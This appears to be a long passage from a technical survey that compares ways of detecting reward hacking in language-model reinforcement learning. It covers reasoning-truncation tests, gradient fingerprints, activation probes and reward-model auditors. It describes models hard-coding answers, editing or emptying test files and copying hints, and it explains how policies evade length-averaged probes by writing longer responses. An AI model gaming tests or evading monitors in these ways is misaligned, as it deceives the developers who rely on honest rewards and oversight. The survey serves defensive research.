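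The comparison of detectors included only runs with an exploit, so it does not measure how often the agent would flag a clean run. Each run also had only one planted flaw. This kind of search for an exploit's starting point would suit the LeetCode environment, where the exploit emerged during training. It would help little in a run like Zhang's, where the share of wrong programs among rewarded ones did not grow and there was no starting point to find.

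## Detectors that read the model's computation

A detector that reads text can catch an exploit only if the text contains evidence of it, and written reasoning often contains none. For example, the models that learned to put a minus sign in front of their answers could reason soundly until the last step.

Models can learn to write such reasoning even when nothing rewards concealment. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models without a monitor, using rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned reward. Some answers were three times the limit, even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across three tasks, a language model that read the task and the reasoning flagged an average of only 18 percent of the exploits. The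 models seem to reason about the prompt's instructions, while training reinforces whatever earns the reward.

The monitor did not read the final answers, and a word count would have caught every exploit in the word-limit task. The experiment therefore shows only that reasoning can be poor evidence on its own. The answer can still reveal an exploit, but when it looks normal too, as with a copied number, a detector has to examine how the model produced it.

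### How early the reasoning is sufficient

Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the task. A model that copies a hint should then be able to give the rewarded answer long before its written reasoning gets there. Their truncated-reasoning test, which they call TRACE (no relation to the TRACE benchmark), has four steps:

1. Cut the attempt's reasoning at several percentages of its length.
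2. At each cut, close the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
3. Estimate the expected reward at each cut. In mathematics, this is the fraction of five sampled answers that earn the reward. In coding, it is the fraction of tests that one program passes, or 1 if the program triggers a flaw in the verifier.
4. Plot the expected reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.

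The area is a score for a single attempt, unlike the AUC used to measure a detector's accuracy. The test flags an attempt if its area exceeds the policy's average before reinforcement learning.

Suppose the average is 0.40 and the test makes five cuts. The table shows four invented attempts that all earned the reward with their full reasoning.

| Attempt | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
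| Copies a hint | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Solves a hard problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |
| Solves an easy problem | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Uses an exploit that needs a long calculation | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.375 |

For the copied hint, the average rewards in the four intervals are 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.25 × 3.9, or 0.975. The test classifies the first two attempts correctly, but it raises a false alarm on the easy problem and misses the exploit that takes effort.

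The test can catch exploits whose reasoning looks sound. In one attempt, a model had to count the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube. Its reasoning reached a wrong number, then appeared to correct it to the hinted answer. When forced to answer early, the model could already give the hinted answer. Early answers also exposed the minus-sign exploit, because they were consistently negative.

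The main comparison with judges used only rewarded attempts, so neither method could use the reward to identify exploits. The exploits came from models trained with a loophole and the non-exploits from models trained without one, though both answered prompts that contained the loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues report gains of more than 65 percent over a 72-billion-parameter judge in mathematics and more than 30 percent over a 32-billion-parameter judge in coding. But because different models wrote the exploits and the non-exploits, the comparison partly measures how well a method tells the models apart.

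They also tested attempts by a single model, Qwen2.5-3B, after it had learned to use hints. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Task | Truncated-reasoning test | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Coding | 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

The non-exploits in this test included every passing attempt at problems without a hint. The model had nothing to copy in those attempts, so it would rarely know the answer early. Attempts where the model has a hint but solves the problem without using it are harder to classify. The test measures what the model could have answered early, not where its final answer came from, so a model that has learned to read hints might get a high score even when it derives the answer itself. The F1 scores don't separate any such attempts from the easier ones.

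In a more realistic experiment, only some of the training problems had a loophole. In one version, hints appeared in about a quarter of the data, all of it olympiad problems. In the other, a faulty verifier graded half of the data. The truncated-reasoning test's score rose above 0.8 in both versions, and the judge scored lower.

### When effort is a poor guide

Wang, Joshi and colleagues discuss several cases in which effort doesn't reliably indicate exploitation. On multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles with few possible answers, their models relied less on written reasoning, probably because they could guess. Models can also keep writing after they have settled on an answer, which raises the area for genuine solutions too. The researchers suggest measuring this increase on questions known to have no loophole and correcting for it. If the initial policy already exploits loopholes,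 the threshold starts too high and the test misses exploits.

One experiment made an exploit harder by replacing hints such as 12 with calculations such as 3 × 3 + 3. The more steps the hint required, the longer the model took to learn the exploit, but it eventually earned nearly the full reward in every version. The large judge missed exploits of the direct hints but caught those of the more complex ones, because the model had to write out the calculation. The truncated-reasoning test was not run on these hints. If it fails on them, as its assumption suggests, it and the judge would complement each other.

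The test also works only if the model writes reasoning that can be cut short. In one coding environment, the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning, so the researchers had to exclude that model. The test could not work in the LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues either, because the model there answers without writing any reasoning first.

The scores can also help find an unknown loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues divided attempts into two clusters by area and asked a language model to compare the texts. The model correctly identified the loophole, which was that the problem numbers contained the answers. It did not find the loophole when the attempts were grouped by a judge's verdicts instead.

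### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues look for the exploit in the model's gradients. For any response, one can calculate how to adjust the model's parameters to make that response more likely. Their method, GRIFT, assumes that reasoning built around a shortcut calls for different adjustments than reasoning that solves the problem. It works as follows:

1. Choose the five layers of the model that change its internal states the most.
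2. Add small sets of trainable parameters, called adapters, to these layers. Calculate the gradient of the reasoning's negative log-probability, given the prompt, for the adapters only.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random projection, and scale the result to length 1. This is the attempt's fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups points around their nearest center.
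5. Have an expert, here simulated by GPT-5.3, read the 16 attempts closest to each center. The cluster with more apparently legitimate attempts counts as genuine.

An attempt's score depends on its squared distances from the two centers, d₁ for the exploit cluster and d₂ for the genuine one:

score = exp(−d₁) ÷ (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂))

For example, an attempt with d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = 0.9 scores 0.67. The 32 examples the expert read supply the outside information that detection requires.

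The mathematics and coding tests compare rewarded attempts by the same model at the same stage of training, so the two groups don't come from different models. The labels come from replacing the correct hint with a wrong one, which makes copied answers fail. On coding, GRIFT reached an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the truncated-reasoning test and 0.1 for a judge. On the law school logic questions, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

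The F1 scores for mathematics show where the method breaks down.

| Method | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Clusters of internal states | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Linear classifier on internal states | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

By step 20, over 90 percent of the attempts were exploits. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it no longer separated the few genuine successes from the exploits. On the logic questions, the fingerprints later formed three groups instead of two, which also lowered the score. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that detection matters most before exploits become dominant. But on hard tasks, exploits can make up most of the rewarded attempts from the start.

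The linear classifier did worse than unsupervised clustering of internal states from the same layers, which is surprising because the classifier had labels. This suggests a problem with how the classifier was trained rather than a lack of information in the states. Jiang and colleagues detected shortcuts far more accurately with probes trained on states computed during code generation.

### How much the fingerprint scores establish

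F1 depends on which class counts as positive and how common that class is. At step 5, Wang, Pham and colleagues list 226 exploits and 32 genuine successes on the logic questions. If exploits are the positive class, a detector that flags everything scores 0.93, above GRIFT's 0.83. In mathematics, they list 109 exploits and 261 genuine successes. If genuine successes are the positive class, a detector that calls everything genuine scores 0.83, above GRIFT's 0.77. So whichever class is positive, a detector that gives every attempt the same label beats GRIFT on one of the two tasks, unless the reported F1 scores average both classes. An AUC for each checkpoint would show whether GRIFT separates exploits from genuine successes better than such a detector.

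The comparison with judges also gave GRIFT an advantage, because GPT-5.3 labeled its clusters while the competing judges were much weaker Qwen2.5 models. On the logic questions, GPT-5 supplied the ground-truth labels, so those scores measure agreement with GPT-5's labels of the reasoning.

The clusters were far from pure. In coding, GPT-5.3 classified nearly all the sampled attempts from the genuine cluster as legitimate, but the test with wrong hints confirmed only 55 to 59 percent of the cluster as genuine. The other cluster was about 9 percent genuine. The method therefore found a real difference, but over 40 percent of the attempts it would accept were exploits.

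Calculating gradients is also slow. Wang, Pham and colleagues report an average of 2.8 minutes per attempt, compared with 10.2 minutes when they put adapters in every layer. At 2.8 minutes each, checking the 256 responses from one training step of the LeetCode environment one after another would take about 12 hours.

### Probes that recognize a model variant

A probe takes much less compute because it reads internal states that the model computes anyway. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, a Qwen, a Llama and a Falcon. They trained a control variant of each model on ordinary instructions and a hacking variant on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of examples that game an evaluation.

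The states of the last four layers were recorded at every token as each variant wrote its answers. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then represented each state with a small number of active features. After a further compression step, a logistic regression estimated the probability that the hacking variant had produced the token. The monitor averaged these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flagged the response if the average reached 0.5.

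The training labels record which variant wrote each token, so every token from the hacking variant counts as hacking, even when the variant answers a question honestly. The probe can therefore succeed by recognizing that variant's habits, even ones unrelated to exploits. Recognizing those habits would be useless for sorting the rewarded attempts of one policy, since the same model writes all of them.

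A partial check comes from variants that the monitor had not seen in training, which were trained on mixtures with 5 to 90 percent hacking examples. Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers and found F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. The monitor's average score also rose with the share of hacking examples. These results suggest that the probe learned something about hacking that carries over to other variants, but the average score would also rise if the probe only measured how strongly each variant had learned to hack. Computing an AUC for hacked versus honest answers within each variant would separate these explanations. The data had no verifier, so the results do not measure detection among rewarded attempts.

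In Llama, the signal was high early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. A monitor that could stop a response early would therefore work differently on each model.

### Finding a short exploit in a long response

Averaging a probe's scores over tokens can hide an exploit that takes up only a few lines. Suppose a probe gives 20 tokens of exploit code a score of 0.95 and all other tokens 0.1. The average is 0.27 in a response of 100 tokens but 0.14 in one of 400, so a policy could lower its score by writing more.

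Wong and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. Probes that averaged over all tokens or read only the last one were very sensitive to response length, and the policy easily evaded them as its responses grew during training. Separate scores for each token did not combine well over long responses either. The team switched to a probe with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each token. They trained one at each of five depths in the model and kept the one with the best AUC on validation data.

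A probe can read a tool-using agent's internal states at each action. The probe in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) learned to distinguish prohibited tool calls, such as opening a forbidden file, from permitted ones. The labels describe individual actions, so the probe cannot succeed just by recognizing which model is acting.

### A direction for shortcuts

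Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for a signal that requires no examples of exploits in code. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations such as a help desk that measures closed tickets. For the help desk, one sentence describes closing tickets without fixing the problems, and the other describes fixing them. They used 60 pairs to find a direction in the model's internal states and the other 20 to check it.

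For each pair, they took the model's internal state at the last token of each sentence, from layers 60 to 75 percent of the way through the model. The *shortcut direction* is the average difference:

direction = average of (state for the shortcut sentence − state for the honest sentence)

The method scores an attempt by projecting the model's internal state onto this direction. It assumes that the model represents gaming a ticket count and cheating on a coding test in a similar way.

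The shortcut sentence scored higher along the direction in all 20 held-out pairs. Wu and Tang then applied the direction to two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, while they trained on LeetCode problems in a setup that let them replace the test function. The direction separated hacking from non-hacking attempts with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57, so projecting onto just any direction does not produce this result. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the hacking less closely.

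But this AUC compares hacks with all non-hacking attempts, both correct and incorrect, and these small models solved few of the problems. If one in ten non-hacking attempts was correct, an overall AUC of 0.97 would be consistent with an AUC as low as 0.70 against the correct ones alone. The true value could be much higher, and Wu and Tang could compute it from the labels they already have.

The timing of the exploits may also have helped. Both models tried to replace the tests from the start, but mostly failed because they wrote new tests that their own programs could not pass. They then returned to honest attempts, and successful exploits took over after about step 25. Any score that rises during a run will therefore tend to rank exploits above honest attempts if the comparison pools all steps. The score stayed flat in runs where the models could not change the tests, which rules out a general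 effect of training but not one specific to the hacking runs. The probes in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) avoid this problem by reading each checkpoint's states on the same solutions, but they are meant to track how the model changes, not to classify attempts.

Where the probe reads the state also matters. Wu and Tang write that when they use the score in training, they read the state at the last token of the prompt. All attempts at a task share the same prompt, so the state at that token cannot distinguish between them. They may have meant the last token of the response, but anyone reproducing the method would need to know which token they used.

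All the exploits were of one kind, and searching for the test function's name would also find them. The direction would be more valuable if it also detected loopholes that nobody had anticipated. Scoring correct programs that needlessly replace the test function would help show what the direction detects. High scores would suggest that it responds to the replacement rather than to the failure to solve the problem.

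### Reading the reward model instead of the policy

A detector can also read the internal states of the model that assigns the reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* applies this to training on human preferences, not to RLVR. Its reward model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The model compresses many internal features into a single score, and this compression may discard evidence of an exploit.

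The method trains two models against each other. A *hacker* learns to write responses that get a high reward without being detected. An *auditor* learns to distinguish these responses from genuine ones. The auditor is a small network that takes as input the reward model's last layer of features before the score. The genuine examples are preferred responses from the original data, checked against a separate measure of quality for each task.

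Some of the hacker's high-reward responses may be good, so the method picks out the suspicious ones with a score that multiplies two quantities. The first is the response's reward minus the preferred response's reward, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The second is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two directions in feature space, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the hacker's. For example, if the rewards are 0.9 for the hacker's response, 0.8 for the preferred response and 0.6 for the rejected one, the first quantity is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. If the cosine similarity is 0.2, the second quantity is 0.8 and the suspicion score is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

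The main test, described earlier, matched genuine responses and exploits on reward. The table adds the auditor's average scores.

| Source of the score | Genuine responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's features therefore contain evidence that its score does not reflect. But the genuine responses came from the same collection as the auditor's genuine examples, while the exploits came from a model trained to hack. The auditor could have learned partly to recognize the source of a response, much like the probe for model variants. A test on matched genuine and hacked responses from a single policy would rule this out.

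The auditor's false positive and false negative rates on high-reward responses were 4 to 9 percent, which implies an AUC of at least 0.85 on each of the three tasks. But the paper reports an average AUC of 0.82 elsewhere, so that average must come from different and probably harder data.

The researchers tested whether the auditor had learned only the preference direction, which they had used to choose its training examples. They built a test set in which genuine responses pointed away from that direction and exploits pointed toward it. The auditor's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, while that of a detector using the direction alone fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

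The auditor did not transfer well to every kind of exploit. Training it on flattery (agreeing with a user who is wrong) helped it detect needlessly long answers, and training it on long answers helped it detect flattery, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and cheating on code tests was weaker, with AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62, so an auditor for code needs examples from code.

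Most RLVR verifiers are test suites or answer checkers, which have no learned features to read. The method could apply more directly when the verifier is a language model, since the model's internal states might show that a response had fooled it. However, developers who use a commercial model as the judge usually cannot access those states.

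## Whether failed exploits should count

A reward-conditioned AUC compares rewarded exploits with genuine successes, so it leaves out every exploit that failed. Some researchers ignore failed exploits because training does not reinforce them, while others count them because a failed exploit is the same behavior with a different result.

Counting failed exploits can determine whether a study finds any hacking. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports an audit of 1,300 runs by agents on very long software tasks. In 13.8 percent of the runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2 percent it submitted work that contained a clear way around the verifier. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132 of these submissions, so the audit found none among the rewarded runs.

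### Reasons to count only rewarded attempts

If the aim is to stop training from reinforcing exploits, a detector only has to catch the exploits that were rewarded, because GRPO already makes a failed exploit less likely whenever another attempt at the same task passes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training process for coding tasks in which a judge model examined only the submissions that passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received zero reward. Examining only passing submissions also leaves the judge fewer attempts to read.

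Failed attempts are also weak evidence of how often a model can get a reward by cheating, so Khalifa and colleagues exclude them from their hacking rate.

Some data sets define a hack in a way that excludes failed exploits. In the *Terminal Wrench* data, as Belenky and colleagues describe them, an attempt is a hack only if an exploit produced the reward. The data include 1,212 attempts by agents that were told to cheat but earned no reward, all labelled as non-hacks. If some of those agents tried an exploit that failed, a detector that flagged it would be scored as raising a false alarm.

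### Reasons to count failed exploits

Counting only passing attempts can exclude most of the behavior researchers want to study. When Gabor and colleagues tested Claude Code, 26 of its 33 hard-coded or heuristic programs for unambiguous problems failed the visible tests. They conclude that anyone who wants to find every exploit cannot start by filtering out failed attempts. They also suspect that Zhong and colleagues missed some exploits on their impossible tasks, where they counted only passing attempts.

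Small details can decide whether an exploit works. Suppose a program for the longest-run task fails two of the three visible tests. The model earns the reward if it changes the expected answers in both, but not if it changes only one, even though it rigs a test either way. A policy may also fail at an exploit early in training and succeed later, as the models Wu and Tang trained did.

GRPO also makes no distinction between a failed exploit and an honest failure at the same task. It can favor the honest failure only if it is given extra information, such as a detector's verdict. A monitor that reads an attempt while the model is still writing it cannot filter on reward, because the tests have not run yet.

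Kezendirane counts every use of an exploit as a positive, whether or not it raised the score, because a monitor is meant to flag the attempt. Of the 14 exploits in the main sample, 12 raised the score. Counting only those 12 lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's AUC from 0.80 to 0.77 and the main small monitor's from 0.64 to 0.62. Only two exploits failed, so the choice could hardly have made much difference.

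Kezendirane also argues that honest failures are harder to distinguish from exploits than honest successes are. In that task the score was a fraction, so an honest agent could fail and still score highly. Under a pass-or-fail verifier, the closest equivalent is an honest error that the verifier accepts, which stays in the comparison when researchers look only at rewarded attempts.

Counting failed exploits makes labeling harder, because there is no false reward to confirm that the action was an exploit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, counts an exploit even if the agent later reversed it or the environment blocked it, but only if the agent's commands show its purpose. The agent's written reasoning can support this judgment but is never required, because models reveal very different amounts of reasoning. The auditors left out eleven borderline cases, including one type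 in which the agent used an edited copy of a checker to take measurements during development.

### One data set with both labels

*HACKTRACE* provides the most detailed evidence because Jiang and colleagues gave each attempt two separate labels. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns at each contest problem and saw test results between turns. It could edit the test file in only one of the two environments.

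The *shortcut label* marks attempts whose final files contain test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible inputs or another way around the evaluation. The *success label* also requires the attempt to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. A correct program with an unnecessary shortcut therefore gets only the shortcut label.

The test set shows how differently the two environments behave.

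| | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 15,200 | 25,352 |
| Shortcuts | 2,478 | 5,466 |
| Successful shortcuts | 333 | 4,304 |
| Share of shortcuts that succeeded | 13% | 79% |

With read-only tests, the shortcuts were hard-coded answers and special cases, which usually worked. With editable tests, 98 percent of the shortcuts changed the test file, and most still failed. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, many of the shortcuts were rewritten test files that were cut off at the limit of 600 tokens per turn.

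Filtering attempts before labeling them can miss many shortcuts. At first, GPT-5.4 judged only attempts that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and a length rule excluded very short programs. Jiang and colleagues later had it judge all the failed read-only attempts and a group of attempts that had emptied the test file. This added 8,413 shortcuts, an increase of almost a third. In the read-only environment, nearly all the additions were failed attempts to hard-code or special-case the visible inputs.

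GPT-5.4 did not judge the remaining 36,661 attempts, which failed without changing the tests. They count as honest. A sample of 901 of them contained five shortcuts.

The labels held up well under checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether there was a shortcut in 95.9 percent of 107,035 attempts from earlier data. A human annotator, who did not see the labels but used a language model to help read the code, agreed on 97.0 percent of 305 attempts, with a kappa of 0.94. Agreement on the exact type of shortcut was only 78.5 percent. GPT-5.4 was wrong in two of the nine disagreements with the annotator about whether there was a shortcut. In both, it had flagged a program that always printed the same answer, but that answer was correct for every input.

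GPT-5.4's input also included whether each attempt passed, so its shortcut judgments may depend partly on success. The labels describe only the final files, so they omit edits reversed during an attempt, which *OWE-Bench* would count.

### How the probes work

The main probe reads internal states that Qwen3-8B computes while writing its final turn. For each token, it joins the states from layers 18 and 24 of the model's 36 layers and computes

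token score = w · LN(joined states) + b

LN is layer normalization, which puts the states on a common scale. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labeled attempts. The attempt's score is the average of its eight highest token scores, so a short exploit still stands out in a long response. Jiang and colleagues call this method MultiMax.

A simpler version sums the standardized scores of 88 small classifiers, one for each combination of layer (22 in total), token position (the average or the last token), and text span (the whole turn or only its code blocks). Another probe runs the finished files through the model in a separate pass.

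Jiang and colleagues compared these with *self-report probes*, which add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", then read the model's state at the end of that answer. One version uses only the final files, and the other uses the whole conversation. The text-based detectors include a regression on 22 features of the files, such as whether expected outputs appear in the program, and TF-IDF, which weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are.

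Over all attempts, the best detector that needed no extra pass combined three probes with the file features. It had a within-problem AUC of 0.997 and took about 8 milliseconds per attempt. The self-report probes reached 0.990 and 0.993 but took over 30 milliseconds. Halfway through the final turn, before anyone could know the reward, MultiMax had an AUC of 0.917.

### Results on passing attempts

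The next table gives within-problem AUCs for detecting shortcuts, first among all attempts and then among those that passed the visible tests.

| Detector | Editable, all | Editable, passing | Read-only, all | Read-only, passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible test result alone | 0.427 | 0.500 | 0.742 | 0.500 |
| MultiMax | 0.981 | 0.906 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Summed classifiers | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
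| Probe that rereads the files | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Self-report probe, final files | 0.990 | 0.969 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Self-report probe, conversation | 0.986 | 0.872 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| File features | 0.991 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.986 |
| TF-IDF | 0.946 | 0.703 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| Whether the test file changed | 0.920 | 0.884 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With read-only tests, the probes stay at 0.99 or higher among passing attempts, so they must have learned something other than how to recognize a passing attempt. They also worked at a fixed threshold, where MultiMax caught virtually every shortcut among the passing attempts with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

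But these shortcuts were easy to recognize. In 93 percent of the cheating solutions, a comment in the code named the shortcut. A regression on seven features of the program, such as how many expected outputs it contained, reached 0.983 on passing attempts. The probe result shows that the probes do not depend on the reward, but it is weak evidence that they could find a concealed exploit.

With editable tests, some detectors did much worse on passing attempts than on all attempts. The AUC fell from 0.946 to 0.703 for TF-IDF, and from 0.986 to 0.872 for the self-report probe that reads the conversation. But only 17 of the original 155 problems remain in this comparison. The 95 percent interval for TF-IDF is 0.51 to 0.88, so its AUC on these problems is probably lower than its overall figure. The interval for the self-report probe is 0.74 to 0.98, so its actual drop could be much smaller.

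Part of each drop could also come from the change in which problems are included. Computing the AUC over all attempts at the same 17 problems would separate this from the effect of removing failures. On the passing attempts, simply checking whether the test file changed gives an AUC of 0.884, and MultiMax's lead of 0.02 over this check is within the uncertainty.

### Training only on successful exploits

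These detectors all learned from the shortcut label. Jiang and colleagues also tried training on the success label instead, which might seem natural if only rewarded exploits matter. The table gives the within-problem AUCs over all attempts with editable tests.

| Detector | Trained on shortcuts, finding shortcuts | Trained on successes, finding successes | Trained on successes, finding shortcuts |
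|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.650 |
| Summed classifiers | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.303 |
| Probe that rereads the files | 0.998 | 0.927 | 0.133 |
| Self-report probe, final files | 0.990 | 0.882 | 0.149 |
| File features | 0.991 | 0.833 | 0.246 |
| TF-IDF | 0.946 | 0.789 | 0.331 |

Detectors trained on successes found successful shortcuts fairly well, but most ranked shortcuts in general below honest attempts. An AUC of 0.133 means an honest attempt outscored a shortcut on the same problem about 87 percent of the time. With Llama, detectors trained on successes scored between 0.45 and 0.70 at finding shortcuts, while those trained on shortcuts scored between 0.84 and 0.995.

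A mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Detectors trained on shortcuts scored only 0.68 to 0.82 at finding successful shortcuts among all attempts. They also give high scores to failed exploits, which count as negatives in that test.

### Why the ranking reverses

Under the success label, a failed exploit is a negative example. Only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the editable-test training data succeeded, so the detectors were trained to give low scores to the other 97 percent.

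Another possible cause was that the detectors had seen too few successful test edits. Nearly 98 percent of the successful shortcuts in the full training data came from the read-only environment, where the model could not edit tests. To check this, Jiang and colleagues trained new detectors on editable-test data alone. They also gave each detector the same number of positives, either 294 successful shortcuts or 294 shortcuts from the same problems chosen regardless of success. The table gives the AUC for finding shortcuts, separately for failing and passing attempts.

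| Detector | Training positives | Failing attempts | Passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed classifiers | All 11,003 shortcuts | 0.988 | 0.816 |
| Summed classifiers | 294 shortcuts | 0.940 | 0.908 |
| Summed classifiers | 294 successful shortcuts | 0.471 | 0.851 |
| Self-report probe, final files | All 11,003 shortcuts | 0.992 | 0.956 |
| Self-report probe, final files | 294 shortcuts | 0.989 | 0.933 |
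| Self-report probe, final files | 294 successful shortcuts | 0.158 | 0.930 |

Both kinds of label gave useful detectors for passing attempts. Among failing attempts, detectors trained only on successful exploits either could not distinguish failed exploits from honest failures or ranked the honest failures as more likely to be exploits. A shortage of examples does not explain this reversal, because 294 shortcuts were enough when the training set included failed ones.

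Using failed exploits as negative training examples was only part of the cause of the low AUCs over all attempts. Removing them raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.51 for the summed classifiers and from 0.18 to 0.65 for the self-report probe.

Detectors trained on successes may also learn what a passing attempt looks like. Jiang and colleagues trained probes only to predict whether an attempt would pass, and these probes also ranked shortcuts below honest attempts, with AUCs of 0.35 and 0.13. Failed exploits seem to resemble passing attempts even less than honest failures do, perhaps because many consist of an emptied test file and no program. Jiang and colleagues do not think pass status alone explains the reversal.

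The incomplete first round of labels had a similar effect, because it marked most attempts that emptied test files as honest. When trained on those labels, the summed classifiers and the self-report probe usually ranked these attempts below honest failures, with AUCs of 0.16 and 0.20. MultiMax still reached 0.80.

### When most exploits succeed

The choice of label mattered much less with read-only tests, where 79 percent of the shortcuts in the training data succeeded, so the two labels mostly agreed. A program that hard-codes answers for two of three inputs also looks much like one that hard-codes all three, so a detector that learns from the complete version can recognize the partial one.

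MultiMax reached 0.997 at finding read-only shortcuts whichever label it was trained on. The other probes were less accurate on failing attempts when trained on the success label. The summed classifiers fell from 0.990 to 0.840, and the self-report probes fell from about 0.995 to between 0.925 and 0.948. On passing attempts, every probe stayed above 0.99 with either label.

Training on successes is therefore not always a mistake, but it is risky when most exploits fail. That can happen early in training, before the policy has learned to use a loophole, or when the verifier has strong defenses. In *SWE-Marathon*, where no exploit succeeded, the success label would leave no positive examples.

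### Invited shortcuts and small models

Both prompts told Qwen3-8B to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". The read-only prompt also said that a program could recognize the example inputs and print the expected outputs. A model that hard-coded answers was arguably following instructions, and it had no reason to hide them. The visible tests for some problems also included a deliberately wrong expected answer, so no correct solution could pass them all.

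To test how much the wording mattered, Jiang and colleagues removed the permission to hard-code answers. The share of read-only attempts with shortcuts fell from 22 to 0.9 percent (37 of 4,000). At the threshold that gave 1 percent false alarms on the main test set, the probes caught 70 to 87 percent of these shortcuts and flagged at most 0.4 percent of the honest attempts. The 37 shortcuts came from only ten problems, so the recall figures are imprecise.

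With editable tests, removing the phrase "by any means necessary" from the prompt did not reduce shortcuts. They appeared in 19.5 percent of attempts, up from 16.3 percent with the phrase. The prompt still allowed the model to edit the test file, which seems to have been enough to lead to shortcuts. The within-problem AUCs stayed between 0.96 and 1.00.

The probes also need training examples of the right kinds of cheating. When trained only in the editable environment, an attention-based probe scored 0.671 on read-only shortcuts and a last-token probe scored 0.592. MultiMax transferred much better, scoring 0.959.

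Both models tested had 8 billion parameters. A more capable agent's exploits might succeed more often, which would make the two labels agree more often, or it might face better-defended verifiers, which would make them agree less often.

### Training labels and test population

Choosing the labels to train a detector on is a separate decision from choosing the attempts to test it on. The right test set depends on how the detector's verdict will be used. If the verdict only cancels rewards, as in *Beam Model Technical Report*, the test set should compare rewarded exploits with genuine successes. If the verdict penalizes every suspicious attempt, as when Jiang and colleagues used probe scores in training, or stops an attempt before the task's tests run, the test set should also include failed attempts. Failed exploits should then count as positives.

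For training labels, the evidence favors including failed exploits in both cases. Leaving them out gave no clear advantage on passing attempts, and with editable tests it made most detectors rank shortcuts below honest work. But including them may still worsen detection on passing attempts, and the 17 editable-test problems are too few to rule this out. On passing attempts at those problems, the summed classifiers scored 0.816 after training on all 11,003 shortcuts and 0.908 after training on 294, possibly because failed exploits dominated the larger set. Developers who care mainly about rewarded attempts can check for this effect by training with each label and comparing the reward-conditioned AUCs.

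## What happens when the verdict is used in training

A detector's verdict affects the policy only if training uses it. Training can subtract a penalty from a flagged attempt's reward, drop the attempt, lower its advantage in GRPO, or send it to an audit.

### One group of eight attempts

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the longest-run task. Two are genuine successes, two are lookup tables that pass, and four are honest failures. The detector flags one lookup table, misses the other, and mistakenly flags one genuine success. The table shows the advantage each attempt gets under different rules.

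| What training does with a flag | Unflagged passes (one genuine, one exploit) | Flagged genuine success | Flagged exploit | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Subtracts 0.5 from the reward | +1.51 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Subtracts 1 from the reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Subtracts 2 from the reward | +1.41 | −1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Drops the attempt | +1.41 | none | none | −0.71 |
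| Subtracts 2 from the advantage | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Audits it and cancels the reward if it is an exploit | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

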